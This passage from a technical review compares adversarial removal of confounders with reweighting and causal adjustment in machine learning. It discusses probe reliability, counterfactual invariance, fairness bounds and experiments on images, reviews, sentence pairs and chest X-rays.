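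In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise ten kinds of object in small pictures. For five kinds, 95% of the training pictures were in colour, and for the other five, 95% were in greyscale. After ordinary training, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) could use the network's features to tell colour from greyscale with 99.0% accuracy. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 78.2%. Wang and colleagues present this as confirming that the adversarial training worked, but guessing would give 50%.

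The 78.2% is hard to interpret, though, because Wang and colleagues report it in a footnote without specifying whether the test pictures had the same skew as the training data. If they did, knowing the kind of object would be enough to tell colour from greyscale 95% of the time, so even a good representation would fail the test. Wang and colleagues also trained a network only on colour pictures, and a linear classifier could still separate colour from greyscale with 82% accuracy using its features. Some of the information about colour is evidently a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

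CF-Net, the network for diagnosing HIV from brain scans, produced one of the better probe results. Zhao and colleagues trained a new adversary to predict age from the finished features, using only people without HIV. Its predictions had a correlation with true age of 0.95 for the ordinary network and 0.12 for CF-Net (p = 0.17). The reduction is large, but with at most 223 people tested, the result is also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.25. Another limitation is that the probe had the same architecture as the adversary CF-Net was trained against.

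They also reported that the mutual information between features and age fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The first figure is too low to be right as an absolute amount, because features that predict age with a correlation of 0.95 must contain about 1.5 bits of information about it if ages are spread roughly evenly or normally. The second figure may therefore be too low as well.

### Why probe accuracy is hard to interpret

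A probe can also succeed when removal has worked. In the running example, a probe can predict Z with 74% accuracy from a representation containing only A, because A indicates Y and Y is linked to Z. Even a perfect adversary would have the same loss on a representation containing only a noisy copy of B that matches Z 74% of the time. But a classifier that follows A scores 80% in both training and the reversed test, while one that follows the noisy copy scores 69% in training and 31% in the reversed test. To distinguish the two representations, the probe must be applied among examples with the same label, where A carries no information about Z.

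Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found this ambiguity in language models. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the confounder was the presence of negation words such as "never". After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy fell only to roughly the rate at which contradiction and negation coincided in the data. A model that had kept only features of the label would be expected to produce the same result, but this model's errors showed that it still relied on negation.

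Kumar and colleagues also prove that training can lead to the wrong representation. Their theorem covers linear models applied to fixed features, where some features reflect the label and others reflect the confounder. Under their assumptions, an encoder that mixes in some of the confounder's features can give the adversary exactly the same accuracy as a clean encoder would, while separating the labels by a wider margin. Training that maximises the margin will therefore select the mixed encoder. Neural networks don't meet these assumptions exactly, but in one of their experiments, a few rounds of adversarial training made a classifier that had made little use of negation rely on it more.

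Methods that use probes to decide what to delete have a related problem. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeatedly trains a linear probe for Z and removes the direction the probe used. When Y and Z are correlated, the probe partly uses features of Y, so INLP removes those too. When Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that did not use negation, it eventually reduced them to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated. Stopping early is not a safe fix. In a synthetic task, when accuracy began to drop, changing the confounder in the text moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before removal.

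### Newer tests and guarantees

Recent work tries to replace the adversary's word with a statistical guarantee. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, limit how much any later yes-or-no classifier's rate of positive predictions can differ between two groups. In the running example, the largest possible difference is 0.48 if R contains only A and 0.90 if it contains only B. Their method works as follows:

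1. Split the data in two, and train an encoder on the first part.
2. Freeze the encoder, and train a separate adversary on the same part.
3. Apply the adversary to the second part and compute a confidence interval for the difference between the groups.
4. Release the encoder only if the whole interval is within the chosen limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

Luo and colleagues tried six earlier methods on three datasets, and these either broke the limit at least 10% of the time or predicted the labels less accurately. Testing on held-out data is an improvement because it accounts for luck in the sample. But the guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice the adversary is a trained network. The confidence interval describes only what this adversary can do, so a representation that passes the test may still leak the confounder to a better classifier. Failing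 the test doesn't prove a leak either, because a small sample can make the interval too wide to fit within the limit. Luo and colleagues considered theoretical bounds that don't depend on an adversary but found them too loose to be useful.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) proves that a certificate for all future classifiers requires limiting a measure of how much R reveals about the whole input, not just about Z. It suggests adding random noise to R. Without noise, an encoder could store Z in fine numerical detail that no test on a finite sample would detect.

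One can also measure dependence without training an adversary. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which checks whether examples with similar representations also tend to have similar values of Z. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where K contains the similarity of every pair of representations, L does the same for Z, and H subtracts the averages. With suitable similarity functions, the true HSIC is zero only if R and Z are independent. Akbari and colleagues trained encoders to minimise it while keeping information about the task. They report that earlier nonlinear methods, including an adversarial one that retrains the language model, left attributes such as gender partly recoverable by a suitable classifier, whereas theirs protected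 against the nonlinear classifiers they tried. Even so, a small estimate from a finite sample can't rule out a dependence too irregular for the similarity functions to pick up, and they explicitly assume that any dependence is smooth.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports near-random probe accuracy in some configurations of another method that needs no adversary. The concept became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the representation, but keeping fewer dimensions can also remove information about the label. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives a theorem for the ideal case. If R is independent of Z, and a decoder can rebuild the input exactly from R and Z, then R has kept everything else in the input. The theorem assumes independence, so one still has to establish it some other way.

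### What independence leaves open

Suppose that R really is independent of Z in the training data. People often take this to imply further things that don't follow.

An adversary's failure to recover Z from R doesn't show that R will stay independent of Z on other data. Suppose a representation outputs A whenever A and B disagree. When they agree, it outputs their shared value 65.2% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. In the training data, B cancels out A's link with Z, so the representation equals 1 half the time for either value of Z, and no adversary, however strong, could use it to predict Z. In the reversed test, A's link with Z has the opposite sign but B's doesn't, so they no longer cancel, and a probe could predict Z with 81% accuracy. Conditional independence given Y is more robust here, because A depends only on Y, even when P(Y|Z) changes. It could still fail if, for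 example, a new scanner changed how Z affects the image.

An adversary's failure to recover Z also doesn't show that an individual prediction would stay the same if Z were different. A classifier working from photographs might flag patients with glasses at one hospital and patients without glasses at another. If half the patients at each hospital wear glasses, it flags half the patients at each, so the flag is independent of the hospital. But moving any patient to the other hospital would reverse their result.

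Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, work out the general binary case. Each patient is one of four types: always flagged, never flagged, flagged only at the first hospital, or flagged only at the second. We can estimate the share flagged at each hospital from the data, but not how many patients are of each type. If both hospitals flag half their patients, the share whose result would be the same at either hospital could be anything from 0% to 100%. If both flag 20%, this share is at least 60%, but only because flags are rare. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions can by itself put a lower limit on this share.

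Conversely, a predictor whose output never changes with Z must satisfy certain independence conditions, so failing a test of those conditions is evidence that the output does change with Z. Fawkes and Evans also show that when all variables are discrete, in almost all causal models such a predictor can use only inputs that Z does not affect, such as A. If Z affects every input, as a scanner might affect every pixel, then typically only a constant prediction is unaffected by Z.

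### Error on the new data

Despite a common hope, a low error on the old data does not guarantee a low error on the new data, even when the representation has the same distribution in both. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, where the input is a single number. In the old data, the input is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. In the new data, it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is always right on both datasets.

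If the encoder adds 1 to the old inputs and subtracts 1 from the new ones, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an adversary can't tell them apart. But the label is 1 in the upper half of the old data and in the lower half of the new data. Any classifier is therefore right about each value in one dataset and wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

They also prove a lower bound that applies when label frequencies differ between the datasets. If R has the same distribution in both datasets, the two error rates add up to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that a classifier with no error on the old data must have at least this much error on the new data.

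This bound can be very loose. If 50% of the old labels and 90% of the new ones are positive, the lower bound on the sum of the two error rates is 7%. But a classifier using R must predict positives at the same rate in both datasets, so its error rates must add up to at least 40%, the difference in label frequency. When the labels are equally common in both datasets, as in the running example, the bound is zero. Yet a classifier that follows B, which has the same distribution in both datasets, has an error rate of 14% in training and 86% in the reversed test.

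Their upper bound shows what is missing. It adds the error on the old data, the difference between the two distributions of R, and the average difference in how R relates to the label. The theorem behind Ganin and colleagues' method has the same first two terms but a different third. For B, the terms are 0.14, 0 and 0.72, which add up to exactly 0.86. Adversarial training on the dataset can increase the third term.

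Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also used Ganin and colleagues' adversarial method to train models to transfer between collections of handwritten and photographed digits. In four tests, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten passes of training, then gradually declined while accuracy on the old collection kept improving. The collections contained the digits in different proportions, so the decline fits Zhao and colleagues' theory, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

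### Confounders that nobody recorded

An adversary trained to predict Z does not address other confounders, and removing Z can make them more harmful. Suppose the running example has a second confounder, W, which is unrecorded and is unrelated to Z among examples with the same label. W equals Y 90% of the time in training, and a third feature, C, matches W 95% of the time. C then predicts Y exactly as well as B does.

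With all three features, the best classifier takes a majority vote. Its accuracy is 93% in training and 73% if only W's link to the label reverses, because A and B can outvote C. Suppose an adversary working within each label group removes B. It keeps C, because C carries no information about Z among examples with the same label. The best classifier then follows C whenever A and C disagree. Its accuracy is 86% in training but 14% if W's link reverses, so a perfectly successful removal lowers accuracy after that shift by 59 points.

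### When imperfect removal is enough

Defenders of removal can reply that they don't need complete independence. A representation may contain information that the label predictor never uses, and Kumar and colleagues accept that leaving some of the confounder's features in place can be fine. Accuracy on shifted data depends on which features the predictor uses.

The running example supports this reply. Suppose that adversarial training only blurs B, so that it matches Z 87% of the time instead of 95%. B then matches Y only 79.6% of the time in training, slightly less than A does, so the best classifier follows A when the two disagree. The classifier's accuracy in the reversed test rises from 14% to 80%, even though a probe could still predict Z with 87% accuracy and removal would appear to have clearly failed.

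The predicted probabilities remain poor, however, because the blurred feature still affects the classifier's confidence. The average loss in the reversed test is 1.33 bits, compared with 1.75 before removal and 0.72 for A alone. Always answering 50% would give a loss of 1 bit. Someone who needs risk scores would therefore need more thorough removal than someone who needs only yes-or-no decisions.

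Kumar and colleagues propose measuring this reliance directly. Their score compares a classifier's accuracy on examples that go against the usual link between Y and Z with a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples, and it is 0 when the two accuracies match. In the running example, a classifier that follows B gets 5% of these examples right and one that follows A gets 80%, so the first classifier's score is 1 − 5/80, or about 0.94.

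By this measure, adversarial training reduced the reliance on negation at every correlation strength tested, though the score stayed well above zero. It made no significant difference in the two Twitter tasks, where the attributes were gender and race. In the synthetic task, ordinary training scored zero and adversarial training did worse.

How much the adversary must remove also depends on the other features available. In the running example, the classifier switches to A only when B matches Z less than 87.5% of the time. If A matched Y only 60% of the time, as a weak signal in text might, the threshold would be 62.5%, and the adversary would have to remove nearly all of B's information to change the classifier's decisions.

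## When removal and adjustment lead to the same predictor

Removal can aim for marginal independence (R ⟂ Z) or conditional independence (R ⟂ Z | Y), and choosing the wrong one can do more harm than removing too little. Veitch and colleagues show that the right choice depends on the causal graph. If the label causes the input, the right choice is conditional independence, and removal can then lead to the same predictor as reweighting.

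### Counterfactual invariance

Developers often test a text classifier by changing a detail that should not matter, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review, and checking whether the predicted sentiment changes. Veitch and colleagues turn this test into a definition. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if the confounder had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability 1,

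f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

They then divide the input according to its causal relationships:

- Z does not affect the Z-free part, which may be a cause or an effect of Y. In the running example, this is feature A.
- Z may affect the Z-only part, which is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. This is feature B.
- The mixed part is causally related to both. The running example has no such part, but reviews do. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful.

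A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only the Z-free part. Nobody can check a predictor's invariance directly, because each review exists in only one version. But the causal graph implies an independence condition that any invariant predictor must satisfy, and we can test that condition on recorded data.

| Direction of the task | Source of the link between Y and Z | Condition that invariance implies |
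| --- | --- | --- |
| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | f(X) ⟂ Z \| Y |
| Input causes label | Common cause, no selection | f(X) ⟂ Z |
| Input causes label | Selection, no common cause | f(X) ⟂ Z \| Y |

The last row also requires the link between Y and Z to be purely spurious. This means that once Z and the Z-free part are known, the rest of the input adds no information about Y.

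When the label causes the input, Z and the Z-free part are related only through Y, so they are independent once Y is held fixed. When the input causes the label and Z shares a common cause with Y, that common cause and the Z-free part both affect Y. Y is then a collider, so Z and the Z-free part are independent in the whole population but related among examples with the same label. If Z and Y are linked by selection instead, Z is related to the causes of Y through Y, so Z and the Z-free part are related in the selected data but independent among examples with the same label.

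These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A predictor can satisfy the one that applies and still change its output for individual cases when Z changes, as in Fawkes and Evans's analysis of binary predictors.

### What the wrong condition costs

The running example is anti-causal, so the right condition is R ⟂ Z | Y, and A satisfies it. But A matches Z in 74% of the training data, so an adversary trained on all the examples together penalises A.

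A theorem by Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, puts a limit on any predictor that satisfies marginal independence. Its error rates in the two groups defined by Z must add up to at least the difference in how common the label is between those groups. To see why, suppose that the predictor outputs 1 for a share s of each group. In the running example, Y is 1 for 90% of the examples with Z = 1 and for 10% of those with Z = 0. The error rate in each group is at least the difference between the share of positive predictions and the share of positive labels, so

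error(Z = 1) + error(Z = 0) ≥ |0.9 − s| + |s − 0.1| ≥ 0.8

The groups are equally large, so the overall error is at least 40% and training accuracy is at most 60%. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference, which is also 40% here. Conditional independence imposes no such limit, because a perfect predictor would satisfy it: its output is the same for all examples with the same label.

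No rule that uses only A and B and satisfies marginal independence reaches even 60% accuracy. The most accurate one is the rule from the previous section, which follows A when A and B disagree but only 65.2% of the time when they agree.

| Accuracy | Training | Y and Z unrelated | Reversed test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows B (ordinary training) | 86% | 50% | 14% |
| Follows A (conditional independence) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
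| Best rule with marginal independence | 57% | 70% | 82% |

The rule still uses B, but with the opposite sign, so B = 1 makes an output of 1 less likely. This happens to help when the link between Y and Z reverses. The rule is more accurate than A only if Y equals Z in fewer than one-sixth of cases. A developer who tested only on fully reversed data would wrongly conclude that marginal removal was the better method.

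Zhao and Gordon also measured how much marginal removal harms prediction on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women do. They trained a network with an adversary that predicted gender, and varied the adversary's weight λ.

| λ | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference in positive predictions |
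| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

When the independence is only approximate, the lower bound falls by the remaining difference in positive predictions. At λ = 5 the bound is 19.7 − 3.2 = 16.5%, well below the observed 29.5%. Income is hard to predict from these records, so near-independence reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising λ to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and achieved almost nothing. The theorem therefore matters most where the label is easy to predict or strongly linked to the confounder, as in the running example.

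### When the invariant predictor is the best choice

Counterfactual invariance would be of limited use if the best invariant predictor changed with the data. Veitch and colleagues prove that it often stays the same. They consider new data with the same causal graph and the same P(Y), where only the common cause or the selection has changed. The invariant predictor with the lowest training loss then also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on the new data, for squared error or cross-entropy, in any of these cases:

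- The label causes the input.
- The input causes the label, the link between Y and Z comes only from selection, and it is purely spurious.
- The input causes the label, the link comes only from a common cause U, it is purely spurious, and the effects of U and the Z-free part on Y add together without interacting.

In the anti-causal case, the best invariant predictor is P(y|a), where a is the value of the Z-free part. By Bayes' rule, P(y|a) depends only on P(a|y) and P(y), and neither changes.

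The requirement that effects be additive is harder to satisfy. Suppose that book buyers value detailed reviews and clothes buyers value short ones. If the mix of products changes, the relation between length and helpfulness changes too, even though sentiment has no effect on length. A predictor trained on the old mix can't account for this change.

A second theorem concerns whether the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss of all predictors across compatible populations. In general it doesn't, because the mixed part may be useful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an input that is 1 only when Y and Z are both 1. Changing Z can change this input, so an invariant predictor must ignore it and output a constant. But whenever the input is 1, Y is also 1. With the running example's frequencies, a classifier that outputs this input is right 95% of the time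 in training and 55% in the reversed test, compared with 50% for a constant.

If the link between Z and the label is purely spurious and the data have overlap, the best invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance across populations. The proof constructs a bad population for any other predictor. If a predictor does better on some examples by using Z-related features, it does worse in a population where the opposite label is common for the same Z.

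The safest predictor is not necessarily the most accurate in any particular place. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, therefore train two sets of features, one for an invariant predictor and one for a correction that each new site can fit with a few labelled examples. In the running example, only the coefficient on B has to change between datasets. In log-odds, A contributes 1.39 for or against Y = 1 in both, while B contributes 1.82 in training and −1.82 in the reversed test. Their method doesn't need a record of Z, but it needs training data from several sites. It also requires the two sets of features to be independent given the label, which is necessary for the intended split but does not guarantee it.

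### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT with an MMD penalty on the dependence between its predictions and Z. They computed the penalty either over all examples (marginal) or separately within each label (conditional). An adversary could replace the MMD penalty.

In the first test, they predicted whether clothing reviews were positive. They created a confounder by adding one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words, so that suffix and label agreed in 30% of the training reviews. Swapping the suffixes gave the exact counterfactual of any review. In this anti-causal task, the swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty. With the marginal penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and penalties strong enough to improve invariance also lowered accuracy.

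The next tests used the natural confounder from the first section, a review's sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. Veitch and colleagues created approximate counterfactuals by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to these swaps, both for the anti-causal label (whether the product was classed as clothing) and for the causal-direction label (helpfulness). On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

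The running example suggests how this can happen. Suppose Y equalled Z only 70% of the time, a link as strong as the one in the review data. B would then match Y only 68% of the time, so an ordinarily trained model's decisions would follow A and not depend on B. The most accurate rule that satisfies marginal independence would follow A whenever the features disagree, but only 79% of the time when they agree. The penalty would therefore introduce a reliance on B that ordinary training avoids. This is at most part of the explanation, because Veitch and colleagues measured changes in predicted probabilities, which B affects even with ordinary training.

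Accuracy on shifted data followed the same pattern. The matching penalty gave the best results as agreement between label and sentiment rose above its training level, but it somewhat lowered accuracy on data like the training data.

The last test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. As in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the confounder was the presence of negation words. The task is anti-causal because annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a label they had been given. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy for the worst-performing combination of label and negation, and only slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did no better than no penalty. Too strong a conditional penalty produced an invariant but useless model that gave every pair the same answer.

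These experiments support the claim that the penalty should match the graph. But in each one, the researchers could work out the graph from how people produced the text, and in the review data they also controlled the shift. The theory also assumes that the Z-free part and Z have no common cause. If they have one, even the matching penalty will discard useful information.

### Why reweighting removes the conflict

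In an anti-causal task, a marginal adversary penalises A only because Y and Z are linked. Reweighting breaks that link. Let Q be the distribution after giving each example its weight:

Q(x,y,z) = P(x,y,z) × P(y)P(z) / P(y,z)

Summing over x gives Q(y,z) = P(y)P(z), so Y and Z are independent. All examples with the same y and z have the same weight, so Q(x|y,z) = P(x|y,z). Now suppose that R ⟂ Z | Y in the original data, which means that P(r|y,z) = P(r|y). Then

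Q(r|z) = Σ_y Q(r|y,z) Q(y|z) = Σ_y P(r|y) P(y)

The right-hand side does not contain z, so R ⟂ Z in the reweighted data. Any representation that satisfies the conditional independence condition before reweighting therefore satisfies both the conditional and marginal conditions afterwards.

In the running example, A matches Z half the time after reweighting (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), while B still matches Z 95% of the time. An adversary trained on the reweighted data therefore penalises only B. The adversary's weight λ also becomes much easier to choose. On the original data, the encoder kept A alone only when λ was between about 0.48 and 1.6. After reweighting, keeping A alone is best for every positive λ, because the adversary does not penalise A and B no longer helps to predict Y.

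Removal and reweighting now give the same predictor. A classifier trained on A alone, using the original data, estimates P(y|a). A classifier trained on both features with reweighted data does not use B, and it also estimates P(y|a) because reweighting changes neither P(a|y) nor P(y). The backdoor sum gives different probabilities but leads to the same decisions.

Schrouff and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. Using handwritten digits with coloured noise, they checked whether a classifier could recover the colour from a network's features. The classifier's accuracy was 99.6% when the network had been trained on confounded data and 48.6% when it had been trained on balanced data, where guessing gives about 50%. Balancing the data had removed the confounder from the features without an adversary.

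*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same target from the backdoor formula. In its graph, hidden common causes link the factors that generate an image, such as a digit's shape and its colour. The formula implies that two factors are unconfounded only if they are independent, and the paper's measure of confounding equals twice their mutual information. For Y and Z in the running example, this measure is 1.06 bits in training and 0 after reweighting. The paper proposes generating new images with different combinations of factors. It warns that a popular form of augmentation, which pastes together patches of existing images, does not break the link between factors, because each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour.

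The proof does not work in reverse, because a feature can be marginally independent of Z after reweighting without being independent of Z given Y. For example, a mixed feature that equals 1 when Y and Z are the same is independent of Z in the reweighted data of the running example, but it determines Z among examples with the same label. Mixed features therefore need separate treatment.

### Methods that combine the two

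A penalty on the representation is unnecessary if reweighting alone gives the right predictor, the data are unlimited and there are no mixed features. Makar and colleagues add a penalty to make the estimates more stable. Their method minimises the reweighted prediction loss plus a marginal MMD penalty, also computed on reweighted data.

They call the penalty a free lunch in this setting because the best predictor already satisfies it, so the penalty narrows the search without excluding that predictor. For a linear model, it limits the weights in the direction in which the average input differs between values of Z, so the model needs less data to learn to ignore that direction. They also bound the extra loss after a shift by twice the remaining MMD. This bound assumes the representation determines the label exactly, which A does not do in the running example.

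Without reweighting, the marginal penalty conflicts with the graph and introduces bias, as it does in the running example. Makar and colleagues tested this by training a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. They left out many women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men. In the shifted test data, half of each group had it. The table gives the average AUC over five runs.

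| Method | Same link as in training | No link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best on the shifted data, 0.06 above reweighting alone. The comparison with ordinary training is less reliable. Given those percentages and an overall pneumonia rate of 30%, predicting from sex alone would give an AUC of about 0.86 on data like the training data. An ordinary network that had learned the shortcut well should have scored at least that, but this one scored 0.71. It may have trained badly, and its results varied a lot between runs.

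The conditional penalty should also have worked, because it matches the graph. Makar and colleagues suspect that it was hard to estimate from small batches, since it compares men and women separately within each label. In the running example, a batch of 64 would contain only about three examples of each rare combination. Reweighting still depends on those rare examples, but it lets the penalty use all the examples in one comparison.

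The ranking was the same in a test with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The penalty helped even when bird and background were unrelated in training, which supports the argument that the penalty makes better use of limited data.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* proposes a combined method, NuRD, that handles features that mix Y and Z. Suppose one feature is Y − Z plus noise and another is Y + Z plus less noise. Even when Y and Z are independent, the best predictor gives the less noisy feature more weight, so the Z terms do not cancel and its predictions can fail when the relationship between Y and Z changes. The sum of the two features has no Z term, so a predictor that uses only the sum avoids this problem.

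NuRD first creates data in which Y and Z are independent, by reweighting or with a generative model. It then looks for the representation that is most informative about the label, subject to the condition that

Y ⟂ Z | R

in the new data. If knowing Z would still improve a prediction made from R, then R contains a mixed feature. The paper proves that a predictor meeting this condition never does worse, in average log-likelihood, than ignoring the input, provided that only the link between Y and Z changes. It also proves that, if one such representation captures everything useful in the others, it is the best of them for every possible link.

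R can satisfy this condition and still contain information about Z. In the running example, A and B together satisfy it, because Z adds nothing about Y once the link is broken. NuRD could therefore keep B in the representation, and the classifier would not use it. Makar and colleagues' penalty would remove B. Both lead to the same predictions, but a probe could recover Z only from the representation that keeps B.

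Schrouff and colleagues showed that balancing alone can fail when a feature depends on both Y and Z. They coloured the noise in each digit image according to whether at least one of Y and Z was 1, then balanced the data. The network scored 90.3% on its training distribution but 67.2% on data without this mixing, with an accuracy of zero in the worst group. According to their analysis, a conditional penalty would have been the right remedy.

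### When the input causes the label

The link between reweighting and removal is different for causal-direction tasks. Take a new example in which A and Z are independent coin flips. A is a cause of Y, and Z is linked to Y through a common cause, so that

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(Y = 1) if A = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| P(Y = 1) if A = 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A is independent of Z in these data, so a marginal adversary correctly does not remove it. A conditional adversary does penalize the representation for encoding A, because A and Z are dependent given Y. Among examples with Y = 1, A is 1 in 86% of cases when Z is 0 and in 69% when Z is 1. Z = 1 already makes Y = 1 likely, so the label is weaker evidence that A is 1.

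Reweighting makes this worse. It makes Y and Z independent, but A then equals Z in only 42% of the weighted data, so a marginal adversary penalises a feature that it would not have penalised before. Z also still helps predict Y once A is known. When A is 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.83 if Z is 1 and 0.74 if Z is 0.

Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend a marginal penalty without balancing first for this type of task. Makar and colleagues suggest that their combined method extends to other graphs as long as the link is purely spurious. This holds if the link comes from selection on Y and Z, which reweighting can undo, but it fails in the example above, where the link comes from a common cause.

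### Representations for estimating treatment effects

Adjustment has a different purpose in studies of treatment effects, and there removing the confounder can ruin the result. Suppose that half of a group of patients are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both groups:

| Chance of recovery | Without the drug | With the drug |
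| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild illness | 80% | 90% |
| Severe illness | 40% | 50% |

Overall, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated ones, because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. Adjusting for severity gives the correct effect of +10 points. If a network compresses each patient's record into a representation that contains nothing about severity, adjusting for that representation gives −14 points, the same as no adjustment.

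The representation must therefore keep the information that blocks the backdoor path between treatment and outcome. A label predictor doesn't need that information, because its predictions are meant not to depend on the confounder. The difference is easy to miss because, as Makar and colleagues point out, research on causal effects uses similar penalties to make the representations of treated and untreated patients alike. Severity differs between those two groups, so an unweighted penalty pushes information about severity out of the representation. If the investigator first reweights the patients so that treatment and severity are independent, the penalty no longer has this effect.

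### When nobody knows the causal direction

Choosing the right condition requires knowing whether the input causes the label, and sometimes also whether the link comes from selection. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer this from data. Their method, SaCRL, uses data from several environments, such as hospitals. With E for the environment, it considers three conditions:

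- R ⟂ E | Y, for tasks where the label causes the input
- Y ⟂ E | R, for one type of causal-direction task
- R ⟂ E, for another type

The network measures how badly its representation violates each condition and mostly penalises the smallest violation. The idea is that a representation can satisfy the correct condition and still predict well, but must lose useful information to satisfy a wrong one. This holds in the running example, where conditional independence lowers training accuracy from 86% to 80% and marginal independence lowers it to 57%.

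SaCRL does not require the developer to state the causal direction, but it relies on other assumptions. One of the three structures must be correct. The data must also be faithful to that structure, meaning they contain no independence that the structure does not imply. The environments must differ in P(X), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). In simulations with 2,000 examples, the method identified the structure in 71.5% of runs with two environments and 89% with three. On simulated data from published causal networks, it was right in 75–95% of runs, but none of those tests included an anti-causal task.

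It is also designed for environment labels. Someone with a single dataset and a recorded binary confounder could treat each value of Z as an environment, but that would give only two environments.

The results on images are less encouraging. On Colored MNIST, where colour is a misleading clue to the digit, SaCRL chose the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs. It scored 45.2% on the reversed test, above the 27.2% from ordinary training but below the 50% expected from guessing. A method that always enforced the correct condition scored only 10.3%, so knowing the causal direction did not ensure good accuracy. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty's weight using accuracy on the test environment, which a developer could not do before deployment.

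PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. SaCRL selected the anti-causal structure when paintings or sketches were left out of training, and a causal-direction structure when photographs or cartoons were left out. The task was the same each time, so its causal direction should not depend on which style is missing. The method's statistical test rejected all three conditions in every case, and Behnam and Wang describe the selected structure as the closest of the three rather than the true one. For now, a developer with a measured confounder has to work out the causal direction from how the data came about.

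## Removal and adjustment compared under controlled shifts

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of treatment at a time. To compare removal with adjustment, researchers have to run both on the same data and control how the link between the confounder Z and the label Y changes. They usually draw training and test sets from a pool of examples with known Y and Z, choosing how often each combination of Y and Z occurs in each set. P(X|Y,Z) stays the same in both sets, and only the link between Y and Z shifts.

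With this design, a trained classifier has the same accuracy within each combination, or group, in every test set, apart from sampling error. Its overall accuracy is therefore

accuracy = Σ P_test(y,z) × accuracy(y,z)

Many studies test on balanced data, where every group is equally common. Others report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. In the running example, worst-group accuracy is 5% for a classifier that follows B and 80% for one that follows A. No confounding shift can reduce a classifier's overall accuracy below its worst-group accuracy.

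The design leaves out much of what happens in practice. A new hospital may have different scanners, which changes P(X|Y,Z), and confounders that nobody recorded may shift at the same time. The researchers also know which variable to handle because they introduced the confounding themselves. The links they create between the confounder and the label are often extreme, which can exaggerate the benefit of handling the confounder, as Landeiro and Culotta's smaller gains under natural drift suggest.

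### Adversaries, oversampling and separate classifiers

In 2019, Wang and colleagues ran one of the first broad comparisons, using the skewed CIFAR-10 pictures described earlier. For each of the ten kinds of object, 95% of the training pictures are in the same version, either colour or greyscale. The test set contains every test picture twice, once in each version.

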